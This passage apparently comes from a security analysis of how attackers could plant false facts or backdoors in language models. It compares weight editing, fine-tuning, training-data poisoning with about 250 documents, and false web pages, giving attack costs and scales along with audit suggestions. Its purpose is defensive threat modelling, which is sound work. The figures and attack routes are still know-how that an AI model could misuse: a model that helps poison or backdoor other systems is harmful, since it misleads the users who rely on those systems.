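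An insider can prepare carefully, but colleagues who know the model will test it before release. Twenty edits would cover two or three well-supported claims, though this estimate is especially uncertain because commercial models can be much larger than those in the editing experiments. A company could have one team plant 1 to 20 edits in a release candidate and see whether another team finds them.

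An intruder on the serving machine has time to make hundreds of edits if the altered copy runs for an hour. But the copy may not run long enough to influence opinion on a whole topic, so the intruder is more likely to target one urgent claim. The company should change a single weight on a test machine and measure how long its checks take to detect the change. More edits would add little to the test, because a hash check detects any change.

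An attacker who controls only the input must fit the falsehoods into each message. With IKE, ten facts would require 330 examples. Shorter in-context methods could fit more facts, and an attacker who knew what each user was asking about might choose one or two relevant falsehoods from a long list each time. A defender should therefore test whether logs and prompt reviews reveal a single added sentence.

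The lower end of each range is more reliable than the upper end. Experiments have shown that one edit can change an answer, but the upper limits are based on invented counts and small models and could be several times too high or too low. If an audit catches 1,000 edits but has never been tested on one or ten, we don't know whether it would catch the most likely attacks.

### Fine-tuning instead of editing

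An attacker with access to the weights could fine-tune the model. In Li and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning all of GPT-J to install a backdoor took 4.5 hours and 67,349 examples, while BadEdit took 380 seconds and 15 examples. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's exact-answer score on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversations, from 55.6 to 40.2 per cent, while BadEdit lowered it only to 55.5.

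That comparison probably makes fine-tuning look worse than it has to be. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, and all came from one narrow task. An attacker could mix in ordinary text, as Slocum and colleagues did. Their fine-tuning implanted claims more deeply than AlphaEdit did, and the documents cost about $80 per claim.

An attacker who needs a claim to hold up in many settings could train the model on documents instead of making dozens of supporting edits. Fine-tuning can also be quick. *EtCon* reports 0.61 seconds per edit for FT-M, which fine-tunes part of one layer, compared with 7.4 seconds for AlphaEdit. Locate-then-edit methods are therefore most attractive to an attacker who wants to change a few specific answers and disturb the rest of the model as little as possible.

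### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning doesn't require access to the weights. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

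These experiments planted backdoors whose trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so the rest of the training data doesn't contradict the hidden behaviour. A false fact would be contradicted. If a planted document puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, many others put it in Paris, and a larger training set will contain more of those. The number of documents needed to plant a false fact may therefore grow with the training set, even though the number needed for the gibberish backdoor did not.

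A 2025 study by Alber and colleagues tested an attack that is closer to planting false facts. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they put medical misinformation into 0.001 per cent of a model's training data. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A filter based on a database of medical relationships caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful responses, and 81.3 per cent of the responses it flagged were harmful.

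This shows that a small share of false text can make a model's medical answers more harmful overall. But an average increase of 4.8 per cent doesn't show that an attacker can choose one fact and reliably change the model's answers about it. A small share can also be a lot of text. In the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used, 0.001 per cent is 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 documents of the length they used.

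Poisoning could affect closed models that outsiders can't edit. But the attacker has to get the documents into the training data, wait for the developer to train and release a model, and hope that later training doesn't weaken the effect. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

### False web pages aimed at chatbots

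An attacker who can't wait for the next model could publish false pages for a chatbot to find when it searches the web. This requires no access to the model's weights or training data, and one page could mislead several companies' chatbots. The effect depends on whether the page stays online and the chatbot keeps finding it.

The most relevant evidence is Ju and colleagues' experiment, in which unedited models often repeated false text supplied with a question. The experiment didn't include a web search, so it can't show how often a chatbot would find the false page or how it would answer if it also found an accurate one.
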